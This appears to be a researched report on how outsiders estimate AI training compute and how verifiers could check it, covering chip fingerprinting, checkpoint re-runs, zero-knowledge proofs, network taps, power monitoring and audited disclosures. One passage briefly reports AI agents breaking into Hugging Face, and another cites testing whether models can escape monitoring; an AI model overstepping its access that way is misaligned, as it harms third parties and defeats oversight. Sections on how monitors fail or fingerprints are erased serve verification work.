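In apologizing over the Solar Open dispute, Ko conceded a statistical point, and anyone can recalculate the figures behind it from the published weights. Upstage's logs and checkpoints added direct evidence that training had started from random weights, but Upstage was the accused company, and a dishonest developer might forge such records or show those of another run. Publishing a hash of the starting weights and of each checkpoint during training would make it much harder to fake a training history after an accusation. A later section covers how a verifier could check such records.

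A and B both keep their weights secret, so neither can run Zhu and colleagues' test on the other's model. They could give both sets of weights to an evaluator, or load them into a trusted execution environment with a program that reveals only the test result. As with a safety evaluation, the test report should include a hash of each set of weights, so that B cannot submit one model for the comparison and serve another.

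## What can outsiders infer about training compute?

An outsider can estimate a model's training compute from its size and the amount of training data, or from how many chips the developer used and for how long. Both methods only require multiplying a few numbers, but commercial developers keep most of those numbers secret. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of four can lead to the wrong conclusion about whether a model exceeds a legal threshold.

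### Estimating from the model

For a model with N parameters (another word for weights) and D tokens of training text, the usual formula is:

C = 6ND

To process one token, the model uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. With 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the total is:

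6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

For a mixture of experts, N must be the number of active parameters, those used to process any one token. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, according to AMD. Suppose DeepSeek trained it on 30 trillion tokens. The formula gives 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the active parameters and 5.1 × 10²⁵ with all of them. Only the second figure exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

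Anyone can count the parameters of an open model, but only the developer knows how much text the model was trained on. For closed models, outsiders have to guess both. They often assume that the developer chose the model size and amount of data that give the best performance for the compute used, so that the number of training tokens D is some multiple r of the number of parameters N. The formula C = 6ND then becomes C = 6rN², so an estimate of N that is double the true value makes the compute estimate four times the true value.

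### Estimating from the hardware

The second formula is:

C = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice, since it spends some of its time waiting for data. Take 20,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly that of an Nvidia H100, and run them at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

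20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The same formula applies to the leaked GPT-4 figures that Transformer cites, about 25,000 A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days. An A100 peaks at about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. If the leak is accurate and utilisation was 30 to 40%, the run used between 1.8 and 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Peak speed also depends on numerical precision. Most chips do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so an outsider who guesses the precision wrong will be off by about a factor of two.

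### When the two estimates disagree

Suppose both worked examples describe developer A's model. B has guessed the model's size and the amount of training data, and has heard from a supplier about the 20,000 chips. B's two estimates differ by a factor of seven. One of the guesses may be wrong, or A may have used the chips for more than the single pass through the data that 6ND covers. The table shows how quickly plausible additional uses add up.

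| What A might have done | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Trained on 15 trillion tokens, as B guessed | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| Trained on another 15 trillion tokens | + 9 × 10²⁴ |
| Had a larger model, with 400 billion active parameters, write 5 trillion of those tokens | + 4 × 10²⁴ |
| Had the model attempt problems, producing 3 trillion tokens, and trained it on the attempts (reinforcement learning) | + 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
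| Abandoned an earlier run halfway through the 30 trillion tokens | + 9 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |

Generating a token takes two operations per active parameter, and generating one and then training on it takes eight. The counting rule determines whether each row belongs in the total.

A has signed a statement that training took 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. B has no reason to object based on its hardware estimate, because training for 115 days instead of 90 would produce that figure. But B also can't rule out 150 days at 50% utilisation, which would give 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

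### How outside estimates have fared

Extrapolating from earlier models has worked badly. Each new GPT had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, and Transformer notes that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern. The research organisation Epoch AI instead estimated that GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch analyst Josh You argued that hardware was a constraint, since OpenAI had perhaps 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and a 10²⁷ FLOP run would have tied up at least 200,000 of them. Counting a developer's chips this way puts an upper limit on the size of its largest training run but doesn't show the actual size.

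Anthropic has corrected outsiders more than once. In March, Willison (2025) published a note in which a writer reported hearing from the company that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The two statements are consistent. If an H100 costs $2 an hour, $30 million buys 15 million hours, or about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation.

The correction of 4 December 2026 covered many more models. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, both said most Claude models released that year took under 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Kaplan wrote that a good number took far less, and McCandlish added that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. Kaplan was responding to an OpenAI proposal to limit models by their pre-training loss, which a later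 section covers.

The claim leaves out models that Anthropic has trained but not released. Anthropic did not name the models it covers, some of which advanced the frontier. In backslashN's LessWrong thread, Vladimir Nesov listed Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 as models that could have used more compute. The figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to a clarification on Twitter that backslashN cites. Comparing it with another developer's total would also require knowing how it accounts for synthetic data, abandoned runs and the training of any larger model that a smaller one learned from.

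Nesov had estimated that Anthropic first trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and revised the inputs after the announcement:

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training compute by 6ND | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Equivalent number of H100s | 50,000 | 25,000 |

Nesov's estimate of the compute fell by a factor of four, but his estimate of the number of chips fell only by half, because he also switched from assuming 8-bit training to assuming 16-bit training, in which each chip does half as many operations per second. He had estimated the model's size partly from the profit margin on serving it, and to keep that margin right he now had to assume that the serving chips were less busy. Because he could adjust so many inputs, either compute total was compatible with what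 outsiders could observe.

Estimates for the largest models remain untested. A comment on *My picture of the present in AI* puts Mythos at plausibly 10²⁷ FLOP, assuming 1.2 trillion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter. If the ratio were 60, as in Nesov's revision, the estimate would be halved.

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's figure, since its models are closed and it has not published their size, their training data or the chips it used. They can't infer much from its spending either. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The 90-day run in the hardware example would cost about $86 million at $2 per chip-hour, less than 1% of that, so the same budget could have paid for a run ten times as large.

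### Which chips DeepSeek used

One dispute over estimating training compute concerns the hardware used by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that the company was developing its next model on several thousand of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which require a US licence for sale to China. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), intermediaries had installed the chips in data centres in countries where they were legal, then dismantled them and shipped them to China. The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release* reports that a senior US official later told Reuters that the chips were believed to be in Inner Mongolia and that DeepSeek was expected to remove technical traces of them before releasing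 the model. These claims all relied on unnamed sources.

In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, published evidence that others can examine. He looked for traces of the training chips in weights released by DeepSeek and three other Chinese developers. Such a method could be widely useful, because many developers release weights without saying which chips they used to train them. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no public sign of the training chips for more than 40% of the models it examined.

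The method relies on the random numbers that fill a model before training:

1. A starting number, called a seed, determines the whole sequence of random numbers.
2. The GPU splits the job among many parallel workers. How many depends on the number of processing units in the chip: 132 in Nvidia's older Hopper chips, 148 in the B200 and B300, and 152 in the GB200 and GB300. The last four are all Blackwell chips.
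3. The number of workers determines where each random number lands. In DePue's simplified example, the first worker fills positions 1, 49 and 97 if there are 48 workers, and positions 1, 41 and 81 if there are 40.
4. Training changes most of the weights, but some keep their starting values, such as those for tokens that never appeared in the training data.
5. The researcher tries seeds and layouts until one combination reproduces the surviving values.

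According to Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, DePue searched about six trillion combinations and tested the best ones on weights he had left out of the search. Under DePue's statistical model, the best accidental match would score about 8 standard deviations from chance, while the six models he linked to Blackwell scored between 49 and 1,385.

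He also ran the standard software on physical chips. The table combines Kasanmascheff's account with *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026):

| Model | On an H100 (Hopper) | On a B300 (Blackwell) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Reproduced all 57,344 surviving values | No match |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | No match | Reproduced 445 of 469 rows of weights exactly |

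Of the other 24 rows, 16 closely resembled the originals and training had partly altered eight. A rented GB200 reproduced all 13 surviving rows of Moonshot's Kimi K3. DePue's team also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*.

AMD's MI300X chip can produce the same layouts if about half of its 304 processing units are switched off. DePue could rule this out for V4-Flash because Nvidia and AMD chips round some values differently. Of the 377 surviving values where the two makers' chips would differ, 363 matched Nvidia's and none matched AMD's. For the other five models, he argues only that nobody is likely to have configured a whole cluster in such an odd way. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026)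 notes that the MI300X is also under US export restrictions. This explanation would therefore still involve restricted hardware.

V4-Flash's match with Blackwell is strong evidence that a Blackwell machine generated its starting weights, but DeepSeek could have moved the model to other chips before training it. A model can also inherit the pattern from its parent. Moonshot built Kimi K3.1-Pro from K3, so the six models do not represent six separate training runs.

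The pattern is the same wherever the chips are and whoever owns them. It would fit the official's account of a data centre in Inner Mongolia, but it would also fit chips rented in Malaysia. The difference matters legally. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, renting Blackwell chips abroad did not seem to be illegal for Chinese companies when the study came out, though the US Commerce Department has since announced restrictions on offshore data centres that serve these companies. The method also can't distinguish between the H100, H200 and H800, which are all Hopper chips and leave the same pattern.

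It also does not measure training compute. DePue estimated that V4-Flash would have needed 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwell GPUs for six to eight weeks, with a wider range of 250 to 4,500 GPUs. He calculated the total compute from the model's size and training data, and used the type of chip only to convert that total into a number of GPUs. Press reports have since repeated much larger totals based on the same kind of calculation, such as 12,000 GPUs for the five biggest runs. According to The Vanguard, the study's researchers said they were not confident in these numbers.

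Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that by mid-November nobody outside the team had fully repeated the tests on physical GPUs, and that the public code lacked the data for two of the six models. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked the results, but has not named those researchers.

A developer that knows about the method could overwrite the unused weights before release. DePue found no pattern in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which could mean that DeepSeek did this, that it used different software, or that training left too little of the original values. A missing fingerprint therefore does not clear a developer. A and B do not publish their weights, so an evaluator with access to the files would have to run the search.

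### Legal thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the first training run. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP is at nine times the EU threshold but just under California's. Anthropic's statement therefore suggests that most of its 2026 models fall below California's threshold, but it doesn't show how many exceed the EU's.

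Nesov's estimate changed by a factor of four. If outside estimates can be wrong by that much in either direction, an EU regulator could rely on one to decide whether a model passed the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold only if the estimate was below 2.5 × 10²⁴ or above 4 × 10²⁵. The figure for GPT-4 calculated above, around 2 × 10²⁵, is between those values, so the regulator would have to ask the developer.

Anthropic supported SB 53 and described its compute threshold of 10²⁶ as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for models from large developers. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that the higher threshold alone could miss some capable models, and that because of it the rules did not cover the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because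 Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently. A company trying to escape regulation would have little reason to request a lower threshold, so the request makes the compute figure somewhat more believable, but it does not replace a measurement.

### Does efficient training make compute less worth checking?

Laws that use compute thresholds assume that more compute means a more capable model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) questioned this assumption as companies began improving their models by having them reason at length before answering. Later that year, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl) said that large gains in mathematics and science had come mostly without larger training runs. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi quotes a METR staff member, writing in a personal capacity, who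 considers compute alone a poor measure because much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently.

For international agreements, the concern is unmonitored developers. backslashN gives the example of Plan A, a proposal to publish algorithmic advances while monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. If a frontier model takes less compute to train than the planners assumed, clusters too small to be monitored become dangerous, and the published algorithms help the people running those clusters.

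The hardware formula shows how the task grows. Suppose a capability first takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and better algorithms then cut the requirement to a third, twice:

| | Compute needed | Chips needed for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | about 96,000 |
| After one threefold improvement | 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | about 32,000 |
| After two | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | about 11,000 |

A secret project willing to take nine months could use a third as many chips in each case. Inspectors would then have to find much smaller sites, which are more common.

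Nesov replied that the outcome depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. He supposed that Fable 5.0 had needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that the methods found in 2026 were about three times as efficient (the second row of the table). Matching Fable 5.0 would still take 10²⁶ FLOP, and matching its successor would take more. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, took a middle position, concluding that covert projects are easier than Plan A assumed and that a pause therefore could not last as long.

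Both replies accept that a fixed threshold covers less each year. Lowering it, as Anthropic proposes, restores some coverage but adds models that someone has to check. McCandlish still considers compute an important foundation of AI development, and wants regulators to also look at what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) describes a similar proposal from Kaplan, which would also give independent evaluators access to the laboratories' internal processes and test whether models can escape monitoring.

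The efficiency argument is a weaker objection to A and B's agreement to report the compute of models they openly release, because neither has to search for hidden clusters. But if A finds a way to train with half the compute, its accurate figure will fall while its model improves, so B would learn little about A's progress from that figure alone. Compute is still easier for a verifier to track than algorithms, because an engineer can memorise a better algorithm and take it elsewhere, while even the 11,000 chips in the last row of the table need a large data centre, a power supply and a maker that knows how many it sold.

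## How can training compute be checked with access to the developer?

B cannot tell from outside whether training A's model took 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An evaluator to whom A gives access could examine the training logs, the saved copies of the model and the chips. The evaluator would have to check that the declared run happened as A described it (accuracy). They would also have to check that A left out no other large run (completeness), because A could document one run perfectly while training a larger model in another building.

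The table lists the main methods. Only the last two are in use.

| Method | What it can check | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running parts of the training | Accuracy | Research prototypes |
| Zero-knowledge training records | Accuracy | Proposal |
| Chip inventories | Completeness | Developers keep their own; shared ones are a proposal |
| Workload certificates from chips | Both | Proposal |
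| Network taps with sealed evaluation | Both, on the machines they cover | Proposal |
| Power sensing | Completeness, on the chips it covers | Prototype on one GPU |
| Audited compute disclosures | Both | Proposal |
| Compute figures that a developer publishes | Neither, without an audit | In use at Anthropic |
| Outside review of internal records | Mainly accuracy | In use at Anthropic |

A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey by a self-described non-expert (David (in Somerville), 2026). Better verification tools would let operators turn the data centres back on.

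### Re-running parts of the training

Developers save checkpoints during training so that they can restart after a crash. A verifier can use the same checkpoints to test the log:

1. A divides the run into 1,000 segments and saves a checkpoint at the end of each.
2. As training proceeds, A publishes a hash of each checkpoint and of the data used in each segment.
3. After the run, the verifier picks some segments at random.
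4. For each one, the verifier loads the checkpoint from the start of the segment, trains on the recorded data and compares the result with the checkpoint from the end.

The verifier can calculate the compute in each segment from the model's size and the number of tokens, then add up the segments to get the total for the run. The developer can't drop segments from the middle, because each has to start from the weights that the previous one produced. The verifier can also regenerate the starting weights from their random seed, which rules out earlier training that the log omits.

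Re-running 60 of the 1,000 segments takes 6% of the original run's compute. If 5% of the segments are false, the spot-check formula used earlier for replies gives a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If only 1% are false, the chance is about 45%. For A's run, 6% is 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, that is about 3.3 million H100-hours, or $6.7 million at $2 an hour.

Checking a run takes less compute if the segments are shorter. With 10,000 segments, re-running 60 takes only 0.6% of the run's compute and is just as likely to detect a log that is 5% false. But A then has to keep ten times as many checkpoints. For a model with 400 billion weights at two bytes each, the weights in 10,000 checkpoints take up 8 petabytes. Resuming training also requires the optimiser's records of recent adjustments, which take up several times as much space as the weights.

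The verifier needs A's weights, data and training code, so B can't run the check itself. An evaluator could run it on A's premises, using A's chips.

Rerunning a segment may not give exactly the same weights, because of the rounding differences that also complicate recomputing replies. The differences grow during training because each step starts from the weights that the last step produced. *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism*, from 2024, addressed this problem. It divided earlier methods into cryptographic proofs, which were hard to scale, and "optimistic" methods, in which an auditor repeats the training and contests the result if it differs. Differences between types of GPU made the optimistic methods unreliable, since either the chip or a false log could cause a mismatch.

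The paper's remedy starts with training at higher precision. The extra digits help because two chips that compute 0.736142 and 0.736139 both get 0.7361 after rounding to four places. A value very close to halfway between two rounded numbers may still round up on one chip and down on another, so the trainer has to record which way it was rounded.

### A zero-knowledge record of training

Re-running segments exposes A's secrets to whoever does it. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a record that an auditor could check without seeing the model's design, weights or data. It would work like this:

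1. Before training, A publishes a commitment to the model's design, the dataset and the starting weights.
2. The auditor picks random items from the dataset. A trains on them for one step and proves that the step followed the committed design.
3. During training, A's GPUs compute Merkle roots for six sets of numbers in every layer at every step, and A publishes them in a chain of hashes.
4. A device on the network cables hashes what the machines send one another.
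5. The auditor picks random steps. A runs each again and proves that the results fit both its own hashes and those from the network device.

The network device provides evidence that A doesn't control. Without it, every commitment would come from A, and the hashes could be for a run that never took place. The check is stronger when the auditor owns the device than when A's own network cards do the hashing and attest to their software.

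FlashProve and Sable convert a model to integer arithmetic before proving anything. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues instead write the rounding rules of floating-point arithmetic into the proof, so that it covers the computation the GPU actually did. Proving each operation this way takes a lot of computation, so the auditor checks a random sample of the numbers. If the sample contains 4,605 numbers, the probability of missing an error that affects at least 1% of all the numbers is at most about 10⁻²⁰ (0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵).

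To limit compute, the proof carries a running total:

total after step *t* = total after step *t* − 1 + FLOP used in step *t*

A would declare a compute limit before training, and no valid proof could exist for a step that took the total past that limit. If A declared a limit of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and each step used 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, A could prove at most a million steps. B would see the limit but not the model's design.

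The proposal includes estimates of what A would pay on a $100 million training run:

| Cost to the developer | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Making the GPUs give identical results every time | $1.6 to 8.2 million |
| Computing the Merkle roots | $0.5 to 1.5 million |
| Storing the weights from the last 100 steps (81 TB) | under $0.1 million |
| Total | about $2 to 10 million |

Earlier researchers had estimated the overhead of such proofs at around 500,000 times the training, so 2 to 10% would be a very large improvement. But nobody has built the system. The figures in the first row are extrapolated from a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s. On larger clusters, developers often split each layer across several chips, and the existing settings that produce identical results then reduce the bandwidth between those chips by 64 to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose new software to avoid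 that loss.

They expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months and list 13 open problems. The riskiest is building a zero-knowledge proof that works at a useful scale for backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust each weight. A fundamental obstacle to that proof would force them to rethink the protocol.

The design covers only the pre-training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It leaves out mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning and runs spread over several data centres. FlashProve works only on mixtures of experts, so A could not yet prove both the training and the replies of a single model. Leaving out reinforcement learning also matters legally, because California's threshold counts that compute too.

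### Accounting for every chip

Even a flawless training record covers only the run that the developer submitted for verification. To establish that the record leaves out no other training, a verifier has to account for the chips that the developer did not use for that run.

A chip inventory sets an upper limit on the compute A could have used. Suppose inspectors confirm that A has 100,000 chips like the H100. At 40% utilisation, those chips can do about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. A's declared run would take up 26% of that, leaving 74% for serving customers, experiments and anything A had not declared. A hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, would need only 3% of the total, or about 0.6% if A had 500,000 chips.

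The verifier could assemble the inventory from manufacturers' sales records, cloud contracts and visits to data centres. The inventory also matters for the other completeness methods, because monitoring known machines can't reveal an unknown data centre.

**Workload certificates** would show what the counted chips did. Each chip, or a small monitoring device beside it, would sign a record of the chip's work, for example that chip 4417 performed 4.8 × 10²⁰ operations between 1 and 14 March while running a program with hash *h*. Nvidia's chips already produce attestations on request, but certificates would have to cover every hour, and any gap would count against the developer. The verifier could then add up the certificates for each program. If they showed 20,000 chips working at that rate for 115 days, the total would confirm A's figure of 8 × 10²⁵ operations.

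Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that designing, manufacturing, certifying and installing chips built for verification would take six to ten years. They also object that a handful of companies own the designs, which makes the chips a poor basis for agreements between countries. Open designs would avoid dependence on those companies but take even longer, because countries would have to agree on them.

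### Network taps and sealed evaluation

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system in which neither side has to trust the other's chips. It adds equipment to existing data centres:

1. An optical splitter copies the light passing through A's network cables and sends the copy to a device called a tap.
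2. The tap hashes all the traffic. The verifier receives the hashes, and A keeps the traffic itself.
3. Later, the verifier chooses some of the hashes at random.
4. A loads the matching traffic into a sealed group of computers on its own premises.
5. Those computers repeat the work, test it against the agreed rules and release a result in a format that both sides approved beforehand.

A simple optical splitter has no software and no circuits that could hide a second function, so both sides can take one apart and inspect it. For the digital parts, a processor that A trusts and one that the verifier trusts do the same calculation, and the two sides compare the answers. Cameras or guards watch the equipment. If zero-knowledge proofs of whole workloads become practical, they could replace the repeated calculations.

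This avoids the problem that a Chinese verifier would have with Nvidia's root key and keeps A's data inside A's building. But either a breach or a faulty chip could cause a mismatch, so the two sides would have to agree in advance how to investigate one.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a related design that limits how much information a hidden run could send out. The computers are isolated so that everything they send passes through a verifier's device, which records commitments to the encrypted traffic. The verifier picks outputs at random, and the developer has to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts them well. Better predictions leave less room in the outputs for hidden information.

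Suppose the permitted computation leaves only 0.01 bits per token of A's replies unexplained, and A sends 10 billion tokens a day. That is 100 million unexplained bits a day. The weights of a model with 400 billion parameters, at two bytes each, total 6.4 trillion bits, so sending them out through the unexplained bits would take about 175 years. The limit protects less well against a hidden experiment whose result fits in a sentence.

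### Measuring a chip's electric current

A chip draws current in different patterns when it trains a model, runs one for customers or sits idle. A verifier can measure the current from outside the chip, with a sensor that the developer doesn't control. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this method on one Nvidia H200.

Earlier studies had trained classifiers on labelled examples of training and other work. They recognised training with 97 to 98% accuracy, but detection fell as low as 43% when someone disguised the training in a way that the classifier had not seen. Kimpson reversed the approach and taught the detector only what permitted work looks like:

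1. The verifier records the current while the chip does each kind of work that the operator has declared. Here, these were reading prompts, generating replies and sitting idle.
2. Software cuts the recording into five-second windows and calculates 25 measurements for each.
3. A statistical model learns to score how unusual a window is compared with the declared work.
4. A separate recording of declared work sets the threshold, at the score that 5% of its windows exceed.
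5. The monitor raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of electrical current. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. Most of those windows came from the recordings used to develop the method, so the figure may overstate the detector's accuracy. A separate day of recording provides a better test. The detector ran continuously that day and caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among customer requests, typically within three seconds.

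It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The chip sat idle for 8.35 of those hours and generated replies for less than half an hour, during which there were no false alarms. That is too short a time to rule out a true rate as high as 6.3 false alarms an hour while the chip serves customers. Even at the observed rate of one per chip every 8.8 hours, a cluster of 20,000 chips would produce about 2,300 false alarms an hour, more than inspectors could follow up.

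The monitor's reliability depends on the reference recording. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip spent idle. A verifier would notice this failure at once. But if the operator trains a model while the verifier is making the recording, the monitor can learn to accept training. It then misses hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work, so a lack of alarms doesn't show that the monitor works.

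Kimpson recommends that the verifier supervise the reference recording, so that no training can take place during it, and spread it over several days. In a rough check, a monitor using a reference recorded in one session flagged 29% of windows from the same kind of work on other days. The verifier should also run known training from time to time to test whether the monitor detects it. In one faulty setup, the monitor missed all 188 hidden training episodes, and this test revealed the fault because the monitor flagged only 0.17% of windows. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because hidden training may resemble permitted work more closely than the known training does.

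An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. Training can trigger it, but so can ordinary scientific computing or a run that computes model updates and discards them all. The monitor also doesn't count operations. However, Kimpson cites related work in which power measurements gave a much tighter limit on hidden compute once the verifier could re-run the declared work. Re-running segments would therefore help check completeness as well as accuracy.

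The experiment used one small model, with 168 million weights, on one chip. Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts to the detector, or the disguise that reduced detection most in the earlier studies. A commercial service runs many models under changing loads, so the reference would have to include all of them.

### Audited compute disclosures

Developers already have to track which teams use which chips, and an auditor could start from those records. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 10 November 2026) proposes that developers regularly report what they use their compute for and that outside auditors verify the reports. Lifland argues that nearly any limit on AI research needs such verified reports, because a developer could otherwise do the restricted work on unmonitored compute.

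A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out a procedure:

1. The company logs every GPU-hour it uses. Each entry gives the user, the type of chip and the time. Research jobs also link to their code and datasets, and entries for customer requests record whether the replies later feed into training.
2. The company converts the hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI systems and human reviewers then sort the workloads into those that improve the capabilities of its models and those that don't. It also estimates how much compute sat idle.
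3. It publishes the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks. The disclosure explains the method, estimates the error and lists discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It also describes about 30 projects, picked at random from those classed as not improving capabilities.
4. A third-party auditor verifies the disclosure.

In Dean and Larsen's made-up example, a company spends 66% of its compute on improving capabilities. After an agreement to slow down, the share falls to 20%, and most of the freed compute goes to serving customers.

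The log would help B check both accuracy and completeness. To check accuracy, the auditor could add up the entries for one model and compare the total with the declared figure. A's run should appear as about 55 million H100-hours. The log helps with completeness because the shares have to add up to all the company's compute, so a large undeclared run would have to appear under another heading or as idle time. B could not work out the training compute of any particular model from the published shares alone.

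Classifying workloads is the hardest step to audit. Dean and Larsen count a workload as capabilities research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety, but they concede that the category is hard to define precisely. For example, an experiment on why a model makes mistakes may help one team make it safer and another make it more capable, so two honest auditors could classify it differently.

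They consider the basic procedure too weak to verify a slowdown, because a company under competitive pressure would have strong reasons to get around it. They estimate that additional auditing could keep the error to about 6% even then, but no company or auditor has tested this.

An error of 6% would be small enough to distinguish a company that spends 66% of its compute on capabilities from one that spends 20%, but too large to rule out a hidden training run. If A has the 100,000 chips in the inventory example, 6% of their output over 90 days is about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice the EU's threshold.

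Dean and Larsen want the disclosures to carry legal consequences. They suggest starting with the safety framework that developers publish under California's SB 53, then moving to financial reports or a dedicated regulation. Executives could still lie, and staff could mislead the executives. Even without lying, teams under pressure to report less capabilities research will tend to relabel it. But a chief executive who is liable for the figures would want to check them internally first. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

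### Anthropic's figures and METR's review

Anthropic has published a small part of what such a disclosure would contain. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released on 17 September 2026, reports how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it allocates compute.

The allocation figures cover one week, 13 to 20 July. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 6% of the compute for AI research and development went to safety work, rising to about 12% within AI-driven research and development. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* says the 6 to 12% went to safety monitoring, depending on the type of research. Safety work could include experiments on how to train safer models, while monitoring means watching existing models and agents.

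These figures are percentages of the research compute, so they don't show Anthropic's total compute or the amount used for any one model. Anthropic also reported them itself, for a week it chose. It plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and have them monitor such figures.

Outsiders have already seen more than this. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October 2026, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The review was separate from the plan for resident evaluators. METR accepts no payment for its work, but the companies it evaluates give it free access to their models.

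METR was trying to find out how fast Anthropic's models are improving and how much of the speed comes from AI. Training compute mattered because a company that suddenly trains much larger models will also improve faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes METR's report at length, lists what the reviewers saw:

- training-compute figures for many areas of the company's work
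- test scores for unreleased models
- the history of improvements in training efficiency
- spending on AI agents over time
- staff surveys and internal documents
- about 15 interviews with key staff

In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup.

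That last finding is probably the best outside evidence about the growth of Anthropic's training compute, but it relies on records and staff that Anthropic provided. The list doesn't include an inventory of chips or a re-run of any training. An error in Anthropic's accounts, or a training run missing from them, could have carried over into METR's analysis.

The public can check even less. METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. As METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR also included a table of the important evidence that it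 could and could not discuss.

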